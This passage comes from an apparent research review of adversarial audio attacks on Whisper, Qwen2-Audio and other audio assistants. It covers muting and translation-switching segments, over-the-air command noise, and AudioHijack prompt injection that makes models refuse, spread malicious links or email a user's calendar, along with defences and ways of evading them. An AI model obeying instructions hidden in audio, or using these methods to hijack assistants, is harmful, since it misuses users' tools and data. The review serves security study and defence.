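Raina and colleagues describe the segment as imperceptible because it is short and quieter than normal speech. But they ran no listening test, and they expect it to sound like static. Listeners could easily overlook a brief burst of static before a recording, but they can presumably hear it. The paper also suggests a benign use, in which a speaker adds the segment to a private recording to keep others from transcribing it automatically.

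### 2024: from transcribing to translating

The follow-up, *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024), attacked the model's choice between transcribing and translating. The attacker can't change the task token, which the service operator sets, and can only add sound before the speech. To make that sound, Raina and Gales first ran Whisper in translation mode and saved the English output. They then searched for an audio segment that made the model produce the same English text when set to transcribe.

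They tested only Whisper medium, because the smaller models translate too poorly for the switch to matter. For French speech, a segment as short and quiet as the muting one switched 43% of recordings to English. Allowing ten times the amplitude raised this to 62%. The strongest segment lasted just over five seconds and reached 98%, with translations nearly as good as those from Whisper's own translation mode. We can learn little about covert attacks from that last result, because the cap on amplitude was twice the full scale of ordinary digital audio and so barely limited the segment.

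Almost every transcript was entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger segment changed only how many were in each language. This would be expected if the first word or two determine the language of the rest.

The strongest segments also switched at least 95% of German, Russian and Korean recordings to translation, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. Some of the errors were added phrases. For Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one when Whisper translated without the attack. The search had apparently found a sound that Whisper transcribes as the opening of an English sentence, so the output starts in English.

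### 2025: partial suppression and a simple filter

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how much fainter and shorter the muting sound could be. On tiny.en and small.en, the sound still muted nearly every recording at a quarter of its original amplitude. At an eighth, the success rate on small.en fell to 9%.

Wong and Shen then relaxed the goal. Their partial-suppression attack rewards the end-of-text token at any of the first few steps, not only the first. A few words may get through before the transcript stops, but the search has more ways to succeed. On tiny.en, a 0.3-second segment muted 88% of recordings completely, compared with 38% for the original goal. On small.en, partial suppression muted no recordings, compared with 69% for the original goal. They explain that the search on small.en did not converge with the computing time they had. Their conclusion that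 partial suppression is the better attack is therefore based on results from the smallest Whisper model, and they ran most experiments only once.

Their word error rates also need careful interpretation. They report about 36% for tiny.en without any attack, whereas Raina and colleagues measured 5.4% on a later release of the same collection of TED talks. Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap, and the share of empty transcripts is a safer measure.

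One defence is to remove the highest frequencies before the sound reaches tiny.en. A filter that cut off at around 6,500 to 7,000 Hz reduced empty transcripts from 100% to between 35% and 37%. It left the error rate on ordinary speech almost unchanged, whereas randomised smoothing raises it much more. But the protection varied erratically with the cutoff. A cutoff of 7,500 Hz gave no protection, and one of 5,000 Hz, which removes more of the sound, protected less well than 7,000 Hz did. Compressing the signal as telephone networks do had no effect.

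Wong and Shen tested the filter only against a segment that wasn't designed to withstand it. An adaptive attacker would include the filter in the search for a segment, as Hussain and colleagues did when they defeated simple frequency filtering on DeepSpeech. Liu and colleagues already simulate varying filters when they prepare their sounds for loudspeakers, so adapting their attack this way is routine.

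### Transfer between Whisper sizes

A muting segment made for one Whisper model does not work on another. Raina and colleagues tried the tiny model's segment on base, small and medium, and the medium model's segment on tiny, base and small. Neither segment muted any recordings. Wong and Shen found the same between tiny.en and small.en, for both full and partial suppression.

Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary words have real sounds, which every model has to learn, while the end-of-text token has none, so each model places it arbitrarily among the other tokens. Their comparison of these positions across models gives mixed evidence. Whisper small and medium place the end token about as consistently as they place ordinary words, yet the medium model's segment had no effect on small. Tiny.en and base.en place it very differently, yet one segment muted both when the search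 included both models. Adding small.en to the search did not produce a segment that muted all three.

Garbling transfers much better. In 2026, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reported that audio made on Whisper small gave Whisper large a word error rate of 53%. The attack changes the features that a separate speech model extracts from the recording, rather than adding noise to the waveform, and then rebuilds the speech with a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. The changes therefore affect properties of speech that many recognisers rely on, and the audio also misled models outside the Whisper family. Garbling is also the easier goal, as it was for the universal noise made for DeepSpeech.

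Raina and colleagues note that an operator could expose a muting segment made for one model by transcribing everything with several models and comparing the results, but they consider this too expensive to be common. Comparing transcripts would also be less reliable against garbling that misleads several models at once.

### Loudspeakers, live speech and current versions

Olivier and Raj, Raina and colleagues, and Raina and Gales all tested their attacks only as files. Wong and Shen also worked with digital recordings. So for several years nobody had shown that these attacks on Whisper would still work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

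Liu and colleagues closed part of that gap in October 2026. Their sound also plays before the speech. One form, closely related to muting, makes Whisper write a chosen sentence and then the end-of-text token, so the real speech never appears in the transcript. When fed in as audio files, these sounds succeeded between 84% and 99.6% of the time on six Whisper models, with the lowest rate on large-v3. Over the air, the attack worked on Whisper base in 90% of trials in an office and 85% in a noisier apartment.

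A second form of the attack inserts a phrase before the real transcript. Over the air indoors, it succeeded in 90% to 92% of trials on Whisper base and 84% to 91% on large-v3-turbo. In a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour, it succeeded in 83% of trials on base. In one demonstration, an open note-taking program built on Whisper recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, which nobody had said, and this carried over into the written summary.

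The conditions favoured the attacker. Indoors, the loudspeaker stood 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop picking up the sound, and Liu and colleagues had full access to each model they attacked. They did not test the other Whisper sizes over the air, and they report no indoor result for replacing the whole transcript on large-v3-turbo.

The sounds were not especially natural either. Twenty listeners, told only that they would hear everyday noises, rated real ones 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.9 for the sounds made for Whisper base and 2.4 for those made for turbo. Protopopov (2026) likewise writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that attacks that work over the air are typically ones people can hear. Liu and colleagues also argue that their attack is stealthy because Zoom's transcript of the same conversation did not contain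 the inserted phrase. But that shows only that the sound failed on Zoom's recogniser, which is better evidence about whether the attack transfers to other recognisers than about what people hear.

The newer Whisper models resisted one method of garbling transcripts. When Liu and colleagues tried to make the correct words less likely, the error rate reached only 16% on large-v3 and 8% on large-v3-turbo, although the same method worked well on smaller models. They then targeted the encoder instead, searching for a half-second sound that pushed its output as far as possible from its normal values, and the error rates rose to 103% and 101%. A defender who had tested only the first method would have judged the newer models fairly safe.

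Olivier and Raj's objection that tailored noise takes too long for live speech is also weaker now. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) transcribe the first few seconds of someone's speech, have a language model predict the next words, and use the prediction to shape a perturbation before those words are spoken. A network they trained in advance generates three seconds of perturbation in about 0.6 seconds. They designed the attack against wav2vec 2.0, another open recogniser. At 20 dB it raised the word error rate from 2% to 36%, about three times what the best earlier live attack achieved.

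## Qwen2-Audio: adversarial noise played through the air

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which someone plays a noise in a shared space to disrupt or misdirect the voice assistants of people nearby. These attacks harm other people, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is usually the only person who sees the output, so it is debatable how much harm follows. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, tested the attacks with white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model that many studies of this kind use. It combines the Whisper large-v3 encoder with a language model of seven billion parameters.

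### A false command and a spoiled answer

In one attack, Sadasivan and colleagues used noise to try to make the model behave as if somebody had spoken to it. They chose three phrases: "Hey Qwen", a command to delete calendar events and a command to send money. Each input was two or four seconds of noise alone, with its amplitude capped at 1% or 10% of the maximum a digital file can hold. When they fed these noises to the model as files, it produced the exact phrase in all ten runs for each of the 12 combinations of phrase, length and amplitude limit.

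But an attack counted as successful if the model merely produced the right text. The model output a command to send money, much as a speech recogniser would transcribe it, but had no calendar or bank account to act on. In a pipeline, a language model would receive that text as the user's request. In an assistant that answers speech directly, the text would be the reply, and any further effect would depend on the surrounding software. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their test left out safeguards such as a separate wake-word detector or a password for payments.

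Their other attack makes the model's answers worse while someone else is speaking to it. They used 100 short speech clips to find one universal noise that pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal values. This takes less computation than also computing gradients through the language model. To measure the damage, they asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe 2,000 clips.

| Noise added to the speech file | Word error rate | Transcripts with unusually high perplexity |
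|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 1% of full amplitude | 21% | 5.65% |
| Adversarial, up to 1% | 28% | 15.45% |
| Random, up to 10% | 21% | 17.15% |
| Adversarial, up to 10% | 55% | 62.75% |

Perplexity measures how unsure the model is of the words it writes, with 1 meaning complete certainty. It is "unusually high" when it is above a level that only 1% of transcripts exceed without added noise. Perplexity measures harm only indirectly, because a model can be confident and wrong.

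Random noise gave a word error rate of 21% at both levels, although one was ten times the amplitude of the other. Sadasivan and colleagues compared each transcript with the model's own transcript of the clean clip, and the model sometimes adds an introduction such as "The transcript is", so some of the 21% is probably a difference in wording, not mishearing. The fainter adversarial noise raised the error rate only seven percentage points above that of random noise, so the serious damage came from the louder adversarial noise.

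### Why a room spoils the attack

A sound changes in several ways between the attacker's file and the victim's recording. Small loudspeakers and microphones handle some frequencies poorly, so part of the perturbation may be lost. The sound also weakens by about 6 dB for each doubling of distance in open space, while other noise in the room doesn't. Timing is a problem because the model cuts the recording into frames, and the attacker can't control where in the perturbation a frame begins.

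Echo is particularly hard to predict. The microphone picks up the direct sound together with many weaker, delayed copies that bounce off walls and furniture. Researchers describe this with the room's impulse response, which is roughly what a microphone would record after a single sharp click:

$$x_h(n)=\sum_{k} h(k)\,x(n-k)$$

Here *x*(*n*) is a sample sent to the loudspeaker, and *h*(*k*) is the strength of the copy that arrives *k* samples late. A 1,000 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres, so a reflection that travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels the tone, while one that travels 34 centimetres further arrives in step and strengthens it. Moving a phone slightly can therefore change which frequencies of a perturbation are weakened or strengthened. People still understand speech in such a room because its information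 is spread over many frequencies and moments, but a perturbation fitted to exact sample values has much less of this redundancy.

### Averaging over simulated distortions

The usual remedy comes from research on images. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced "expectation over transformation", in which the attacker optimises one example for its average result over many distorted versions. With this method, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the attacker solves

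$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)),\,t\big)$$

where each *Tᵢ* is a simulated distortion, such as a particular room or a small shift in time. Chen and colleagues average over user requests in a similar way, using 100 for each attack.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two noises, and a loss below 1 is enough to produce the target phrase. The numbers are invented.

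| | As a file | Small office | Large hall | Phone moved slightly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.45 |
| Noise B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

An attacker who tests only the audio file will choose noise that works there but fails everywhere else. Averaging over rooms favors noise that works across them. When a change to the noise helps in one room and hurts in another, its gradients tend to cancel, so the search builds up changes that help in every room.

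Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used this method against DeepSpeech, with 615 impulse responses recorded in real places. They hid each of three short phrases in each of two pieces of music, making six clips. All six worked on ten plays out of ten, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. They had chosen each clip by playing 500 intermediate versions and keeping the one with the faintest perturbation among those that always worked. Without the impulse responses, they could still make one of the phrases work, but the perturbation needed more than twice the power of the music instead of roughly a tenth.

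Protopopov left out one distortion at a time in his attack on wav2vec 2.0. With all of them, the recogniser produced the exact target sentence on four plays out of ten. That fell to two without the loudspeaker and microphone response, one without time shifts, and none without simulated rooms. He tested only one sound per condition, so the difference between one and two successes means little. The effect of the simulated rooms is clearer, because leaving them out raised the word error rate against the target sentence from 9% to 87%.

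Averaging doesn't remove the difficulty. *Imperio* reports tests on Kaldi in which five of 20 sounds worked in a laboratory with little echo, one worked with more echo, and none worked with the most echo. Simulating longer echoes kept two of the 20 working in all three conditions, but also added more noise. Surprisingly, sounds prepared for rooms like the real one did no better than sounds prepared for rooms of all sizes. Each kind succeeded in six cases out of 60.

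### From a Chromebook to an iPhone

Sadasivan and colleagues shifted the adversarial noise in time, added random noise and deleted random bands of frequencies instead of simulating rooms. Developers also delete frequency bands when training speech recognisers. The researchers then played the result through an HP Chromebook's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

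| Distortions simulated during preparation | Runs that produced the target phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and random noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and deleted frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Deleting frequencies made the main difference, probably because echoes and small loudspeakers also weaken some frequencies unpredictably. Noise that works with random bands missing can therefore withstand much of the distortion a room adds. This could explain why the attack needed no simulated rooms, although Protopopov's failed without them. The phone may also have been close to the laptop, where echo matters less. The paper gives no distance, playback volume or description of the room.

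Each percentage comes from ten runs of the model, and Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how many separate recordings they made. They link only "Hey Qwen" to an over-the-air success rate, so the 100% may not hold for the command to send money. Nobody was speaking during this test either.

In their 2025 preprint, Sadasivan and colleagues tested the attack on answer quality by playing 25 speech clips together with the universal noise and running the model four times on each recording. Average perplexity was 14.1, compared with 3.0 for random noise of similar strength and 1.0 for speech alone. In one example, the speech was "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" and the model wrote "Peter, look at the front of this dino." They report no word error rate for these recordings.

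The comparison with random noise is useful because any noise in a room makes transcription harder. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* included a similar control, in which unaltered speech that was played and re-recorded had a word error rate of 7.45%, compared with 78.23% for the altered speech. Neither experiment shows what would happen at a distance. The Chromebook apparently played both the speech and the noise, whereas a real user holds the phone close and the attacker may be across the room.

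### A different instruction and three filters

Sadasivan and colleagues call their attack transferable, but they tested only whether it still worked under a new system instruction, the text a developer gives a model before the user speaks. They told Qwen2-Audio that it was a voice assistant and should ignore background noise. The "Hey Qwen" noise still worked every time over the air, and the universal noise still gave an average perplexity of 12. The instruction probably helped little because the noise had already altered the features that the language model receives. They did not try the noises on any other model and leave black-box transfer to future work.

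The researchers also tested three ways of processing the "Hey Qwen" noise before it reached the model. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth in either direction stopped the iPhone recording, but the original file still worked. Software that removes background noise stopped the recording only at full strength; at three-quarters strength, the attack succeeded every time. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped the recording at every setting. It also stopped the original file at every setting except the highest quality, where half the attempts succeeded.

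The recording was easier to stop than the file, presumably because playback had already damaged the perturbation. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about the filters. An attacker who did could include them among the simulated distortions, just as Sadasivan and colleagues made their noise resistant to time shifts. EnCodec's codebook would block ordinary gradients, but Chen and colleagues have already worked around this in models that use discrete tokens. The paper also doesn't report whether any of this processing makes Qwen2-Audio worse at understanding ordinary speech.

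### When somebody else is using the assistant

Yakura and Sakuma pointed out in 2018 that a single broadcast could reach every phone in a building. Sound spreads to devices without their owners doing anything, whereas an image has to appear in front of a camera. Even when the attacker's command fails, the sound may stop the assistant from doing what its owner asked.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, measured both effects. They mixed distorted, accented or foreign-language commands, and some inaudible ones, with a user's speech and played the result to 11 models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. The attacks needed no gradients. On average, the models followed the attacker in 49% of tests and completed the user's task in 25%, compared with 76% without an attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's task under attack most often, at 41%, but also followed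 the attacker most often, at 69%. The tools were simulated and the scoring relied partly on another model's judgement, so these figures are not rates of real damage.

In tests with real loudspeakers at half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. A command in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 trials on three models at two to five metres.

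A defence by Liu, Li and colleagues separates the recording into two tracks, checks whether the voices differ, and blocks the request if the second track contains a meaningful command. False alarms were at most 1.5% with street, bus, station or park noise, but reached 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. The defence therefore raises the most false alarms in the shared spaces where this attack is a concern. The defence might also miss a noise like the one made for Qwen2-Audio, because it ignores a second track in which a separate recogniser finds no words.

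### Noise that people hear but do not understand

Sadasivan and colleagues call their noise stealthy and imagine an attacker playing it "without the user noticing", but they ran no listening test. If a phone can pick up a sound from a laptop's loudspeaker, and a recording made at 16,000 samples per second can capture its frequencies, people can normally hear it too. In a quiet room, bystanders would almost certainly hear the noise, but they would have little reason to think it contained a command.

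Yakura and Sakuma's listening test supports that distinction. They played each of their six sounds to 25 people online. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, and some compared it to a bad phone connection or birds in the background. Nobody made out the hidden phrase. Even when given a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one. That noise was mixed with music, so listeners would probably notice noise played on its own more often.

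Liu, Li and colleagues asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory, who were using a phone assistant, whether they noticed the commands and, separately, whether they understood them. The volunteers often noticed the distorted commands. When commands were in dialect or a foreign language, they might hear a voice without understanding the request. Efforts to make over-the-air noise harder to notice have had less success. Protopopov used frequency masking to reduce his perturbation, but people still heard it as noise, even after more than two days of computing for one sound.

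## AudioHijack: hidden instructions in recordings given to an assistant

In auditory prompt injection, an attacker alters a recording that a user later gives to an assistant. The user asks what the speakers decided, or which instruments are playing, and instead of answering, the assistant refuses to help, passes on a malicious link or emails the user's calendar to a stranger. Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, presented a large study of auditory prompt injection at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They call their attack AudioHijack.

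In AudioHijack, the user gives the altered audio to the assistant, whereas the noise attacks on Qwen2-Audio needed a loudspeaker near the victim. An attacker could put the audio in an online video or play it in a meeting that an assistant is summarising. Some assistants also fetch audio on their own. Chen and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves and connect to services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It may process an altered voice message without its owner knowing.

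Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has the parameters of the target model or of a close relative.

### The 2023 forerunner

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, had already hidden instructions in sound. Their audio target was PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images, sound and other kinds of input. Adding the instruction directly to the input, for example as a voice, did not work on the models they tried. They also considered altering a clip until its features matched those of a written instruction, but the model's sound and text components come from different systems and place their vectors in different regions. PandaGPT also compresses a whole clip into one vector, the same size as the vector its language model uses for a single text token.

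They succeeded instead by altering a clip so that the model began its reply with text they had chosen, such as a promise to follow a certain instruction. A chatbot's earlier replies remain in the conversation and influence later ones, so the model then tended to keep the promise. In one example, the hidden instruction was to mention Italy. In another, PandaGPT answered a question about a sound with a phishing message.

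Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not report success rates. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left imperceptible perturbations to future work. The user could also read the injected instruction in the first reply.

Chen and colleagues call this the only earlier study of auditory prompt injection. That is true only on a narrow definition, since Hou, He and colleagues also tested five models against malicious audio in four scenarios, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. But AudioHijack develops the 2023 approach, in which the attacker controls the start of the reply. Chen and colleagues had to solve three problems to make it practical.

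### Finding a gradient through audio tokens

In models with discrete tokens, the step that matches sound to a codebook blocks the gradient. A common workaround is to pass the gradient straight through, as if the step were not there. This requires the vectors before and after the step to have the same number of entries. In these models they generally don't, because the vectors before the step come from the audio encoder and those after it belong to the language model.

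The smooth approximation that Chen and colleagues used instead turns the all-or-nothing choice of a code into a graded one. In simplified form, the weight of code *k* depends on its distance *d* from the sound:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Suppose a stretch of sound is at distance 1.0 from code A, 1.2 from code B and 3.0 from code C. The model picks A. If a tiny change moves the first two distances to 1.05 and 1.15, the model still picks A, so the attacker learns nothing from its choice. But the graded weights go from 51%, 42% and 7% to 49%, 44% and 7%, which shows the attacker that the change moves the sound towards B. The attacker can then continue in that direction until the model picks B.

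The method also adds some randomness to the weights. The model still chooses codes as normal when producing a reply, so the attacker optimises against its real behaviour and uses the graded version only to decide what to change next.

### Competing with the user's request for attention

The attacker's second problem is not knowing what the user will ask. A sound optimised for "Transcribe this" may fail when the user says "Who is speaking?", because the model bases its reply on the request as well as the recording.

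Each time a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes. The weights add up to one, so more attention to the audio leaves less for the developer's instructions and the user's request. Chen and colleagues found that the altered audio received more of the attention in successful attacks, while in failed ones attention had shifted to the user's unfamiliar request.

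They responded in two ways. They averaged the loss over 100 sample requests, and they added a penalty for too little attention to the audio:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\max\{\kappa-W,\;0\}$$

*W* is the average share of attention that the audio receives while the model writes the attacker's text, and *κ* is a minimum that the attacker chooses. The penalty is zero once the share reaches the minimum.

To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the attack on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI. Sounds prepared with a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, produced the intended behaviour on new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Sounds prepared with many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time in every case. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points when the sounds were prepared with a single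 pair, but only 1 to 14 when they were prepared with many requests. Using varied requests therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Twenty sample requests were enough to keep the success rate above 64%.

The unaltered part of a long recording also weakens the attack. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of each clip so that Gemma-3n, the smallest model they tested, would say it heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time in one-minute clips but only 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised the rate to 89%. An attacker can therefore compromise a long podcast by altering a small part of it, at least for this simple goal.

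Chen and colleagues optimised each AudioHijack perturbation for a particular recording, so although it works across many requests, it is not universal. An attacker in an online meeting would have to play a prepared clip, because the method can't alter what they are about to say.

### Hiding the change in an echo

The third problem is that the user may listen to the recording. Controlling a whole sentence of the model's output, whatever the user asks, normally takes a fairly strong perturbation, and added noise that strong often sounds like electronic interference.

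Chen and colleagues disguise their attack as echo, which is an obstacle for attacks played over the air. They adapted the idea from work that two of them published in 2024. AudioHijack adds faint, delayed copies of a recording to the original, as a room would, and the attacker adjusts the strengths of the copies until the model writes the chosen text. The attacker starts from an echo measured in a real room and lets it vary from one short stretch of the recording to the next. A penalty keeps the result close to natural echo.

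This probably helps because the perturbation consists of copies of the recording's own sound. Its energy lies mostly at frequencies where the recording is already strong, and it fades soon after the recording goes quiet. Steady noise would continue through the pauses, where it is easier to hear.

Chen and colleagues compared the echo method with two ways of adding noise, on speech, everyday sounds and music. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios they measured, rounded to whole decibels.

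| Method | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, with a cap on each sample | 10 dB | 13 dB | 15 dB |
| Added noise, with a penalty on its overall size | 22 dB | 25 dB | 27 dB |
| Echo-shaped change | 29 dB | 29 dB | 30 dB |

These figures make the echo method look better than the evidence warrants, because the rows use different reference recordings. For added noise, the reference is the original, but for the echo method it is a copy to which Chen and colleagues had already added natural echo. The 29 dB for speech therefore excludes the change caused by the natural echo. If that echo had a tenth of the recording's power, adding it would by itself give a ratio of only 10 dB against the original.

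Chen and colleagues chose this reference to make the comparison fair. One argument for it is that a listener who has never heard the original can't tell whether the echo was there from the start. This is more convincing for a meeting recorded in a large room than for a studio podcast that suddenly starts to echo.

They also scored the altered speech with PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. The echo method scored 3.2 and the better of the two noise methods scored 2.2, but this comparison has the same problem with the reference.

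Neither measure can replace a listening test like the one Qin and colleagues ran for their masked perturbations, and Chen and colleagues state that their experiments involved no human subjects. They left masking out of their comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes masked perturbations. That is a good reason to doubt that such perturbations would survive a defence, but it doesn't show which method people would notice less. The claim that AudioHijack is imperceptible is plausible, and the team has put samples online for anyone to hear, but nobody has yet tested the claim properly.

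### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour. An altered recording could make a model claim that it cannot hear, refuse an ordinary request, state something false, pass on a malicious link, adopt a strange persona or misuse a tool. They tested the first five on all 13 models.

For each model, the researchers prepared ten altered recordings, two for each of the five kinds, and tried each recording with 100 requests not used in preparing it. That makes 13,000 trials but only 130 altered recordings, so the results measure variation between requests better than variation between recordings.

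The attackers' exact target text appeared in 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three commercial language models then judged whether each reply as a whole showed the intended behaviour, and by this measure the attack succeeded 84% to 94% of the time. The second range is lower partly because some models, such as VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the attackers' false claim and corrected it later in the same reply.

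The paper's abstract reports average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. Both figures match the averages for tool misuse, which Chen and colleagues tested on only three models.

The attack worked about equally well on models with discrete tokens and models with continuous features, except for SpeechGPT. There, the exact text appeared in 23% to 57% of replies, and the intended behaviour in 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute these lower rates to SpeechGPT's codebook, which has 1,000 entries, while the other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300. With fewer codes, an attacker has fewer ways to steer the model in small steps.

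That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one model that differs from the others in more than its codebook. A better test would vary only the size of the codebook. Even if the explanation is right, shrinking the codebook as a defence would make the model worse at understanding ordinary sound, because coarser rounding also discards information the model needs.

The length of the user's request had little effect on the attack's success. Results varied more when users spoke their requests than when they typed them, and success fell slightly for spoken requests of more than 100 tokens. Making the model's output more random weakened the attack, especially for tool misuse, where one wrong character can break a command. But the success rate on Voxtral-Mini stayed above 60% even at almost twice the normal randomness setting.

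### Tool misuse

Sadasivan and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio write commands, but it had no tools to carry them out. A model that has tools uses them by writing a short command in a fixed format, which the surrounding software recognises and runs. An attacker who can dictate what such a model writes can therefore make it use its tools.

Chen and colleagues gave three models tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with valid syntax and the correct details. Where the table shows a range, they tested both sounds that made the model write the formatted command directly and sounds that first made it agree to the action in ordinary language.

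| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Dictating the formatted command usually worked better than giving an instruction in plain language. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models complete such commands more reliably because developers have trained them so heavily to produce structured output.

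This shortcut doesn't work for the calendar attack, because the attacker doesn't know what the calendar contains and so can't write the email in advance. The model has to read the calendar and then compose the second command itself. Voxtral-Mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending the email, which counted as a failed attack in the test. In practice, the outcome would depend on the user, who had asked only about a recording and would have reason to be suspicious when asked about emailing their calendar.

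### Commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI

Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial services. Two of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, are hosted versions of models whose parameters the team had on its own machines. The third, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a larger language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of three billion. The team attacked it with sounds prepared on Voxtral-Mini.

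| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal, same model available locally | Voxtral-Mini, same model available locally | Voxtral-Small, only the encoder shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a strange persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
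| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the team chose 50 trials that had already succeeded locally, so these percentages don't measure how often a fresh attack would succeed. Even among these trials, tool misuse succeeded only 58% and 65% of the time on the services that ran the same models. The team didn't know how the services present tools to the model, which may have caused some commands to fail. Randomness in the model's word choice could also make a trial that succeeded once fail the next time.

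The first two columns show that an attack prepared on a downloaded model can work on the company's hosted copy. They are weak evidence about closed models, because the attacker had in effect inspected the target. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer. The attack succeeded less often there for all but one kind of misbehaviour, and least often for malicious links, where the model has to reproduce an address exactly. The shared encoder presumably helped, but the experiment had no comparison model with a different encoder, so it can't show how much.

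Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not yet transfer well between models, especially models from different families. They mention Google's Gemini Live and ChatGPT's recording mode as services where people give outside audio to an assistant, but they did not attack either. They reported the vulnerabilities to Microsoft and Mistral.

### Five attempts at defence

In the simplest defence, Chen and colleagues warned Voxtral-Mini about auditory prompt injection and gave it one example of a normal reply and one of a hijacked reply. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and malicious links. The figure applies only to this test, although Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) gives 7% as the effect of current defences in general.

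The researchers also had the model check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of ordinary replies. It worked best on openly malicious replies and almost never caught an unjustified refusal or a claim that the audio was empty, because assistants also give such answers for legitimate reasons.

Two other methods assume, like the older detectors, that adversarial examples are fragile, so they disturb the audio and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen altered recording looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model scored between 0.71 and 0.85. When the detector was set so that its false-alarm and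 missed-attack rates were equal, both were still between 21% and 36%.

A defence that distorts the sound itself, as WaveGuard did for speech recognisers, scored below 0.6. Chen and colleagues tested a modified version of WaveGuard. The original compares two transcripts, but an assistant may answer the same question in different words each time, so they compared probabilities instead. They also left out reconstruction from the mel spectrogram, one of the two distortions that had held up best against an adaptive attacker on DeepSpeech.

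The most successful defence was based on detecting shifts in the model's attention. If AudioHijack works by drawing attention away from the user's request, the shift should be measurable inside the model. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention each part of the model gave to the audio and how much to the request, and trained a simple classifier on the differences. It caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged had been altered.

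In everyday use, the second figure would be much lower, because nearly all recordings are harmless. Chen and colleagues don't say what share of their test recordings were altered. If half were, the two figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 2% of ordinary recordings. A service where one recording in 10,000 is altered would then get around 200 false alarms for every attack it caught. It might still use the classifier to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but it could hardly block every flagged recording.

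An attacker who knows about the classifier can evade it more often by making the model pay less attention to the altered audio. When Chen and colleagues lowered the minimum in the attention penalty, the share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. This was a mild adaptive attack because it changed only one setting. It did not optimise the sound against the classifier, as attackers had done against early defences for speech recognisers.

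Attention monitoring also requires access to the model's internals. Microsoft or Mistral could add it to their services, but a company whose app receives only replies from those services could not.

### Files, loudspeakers and news reports

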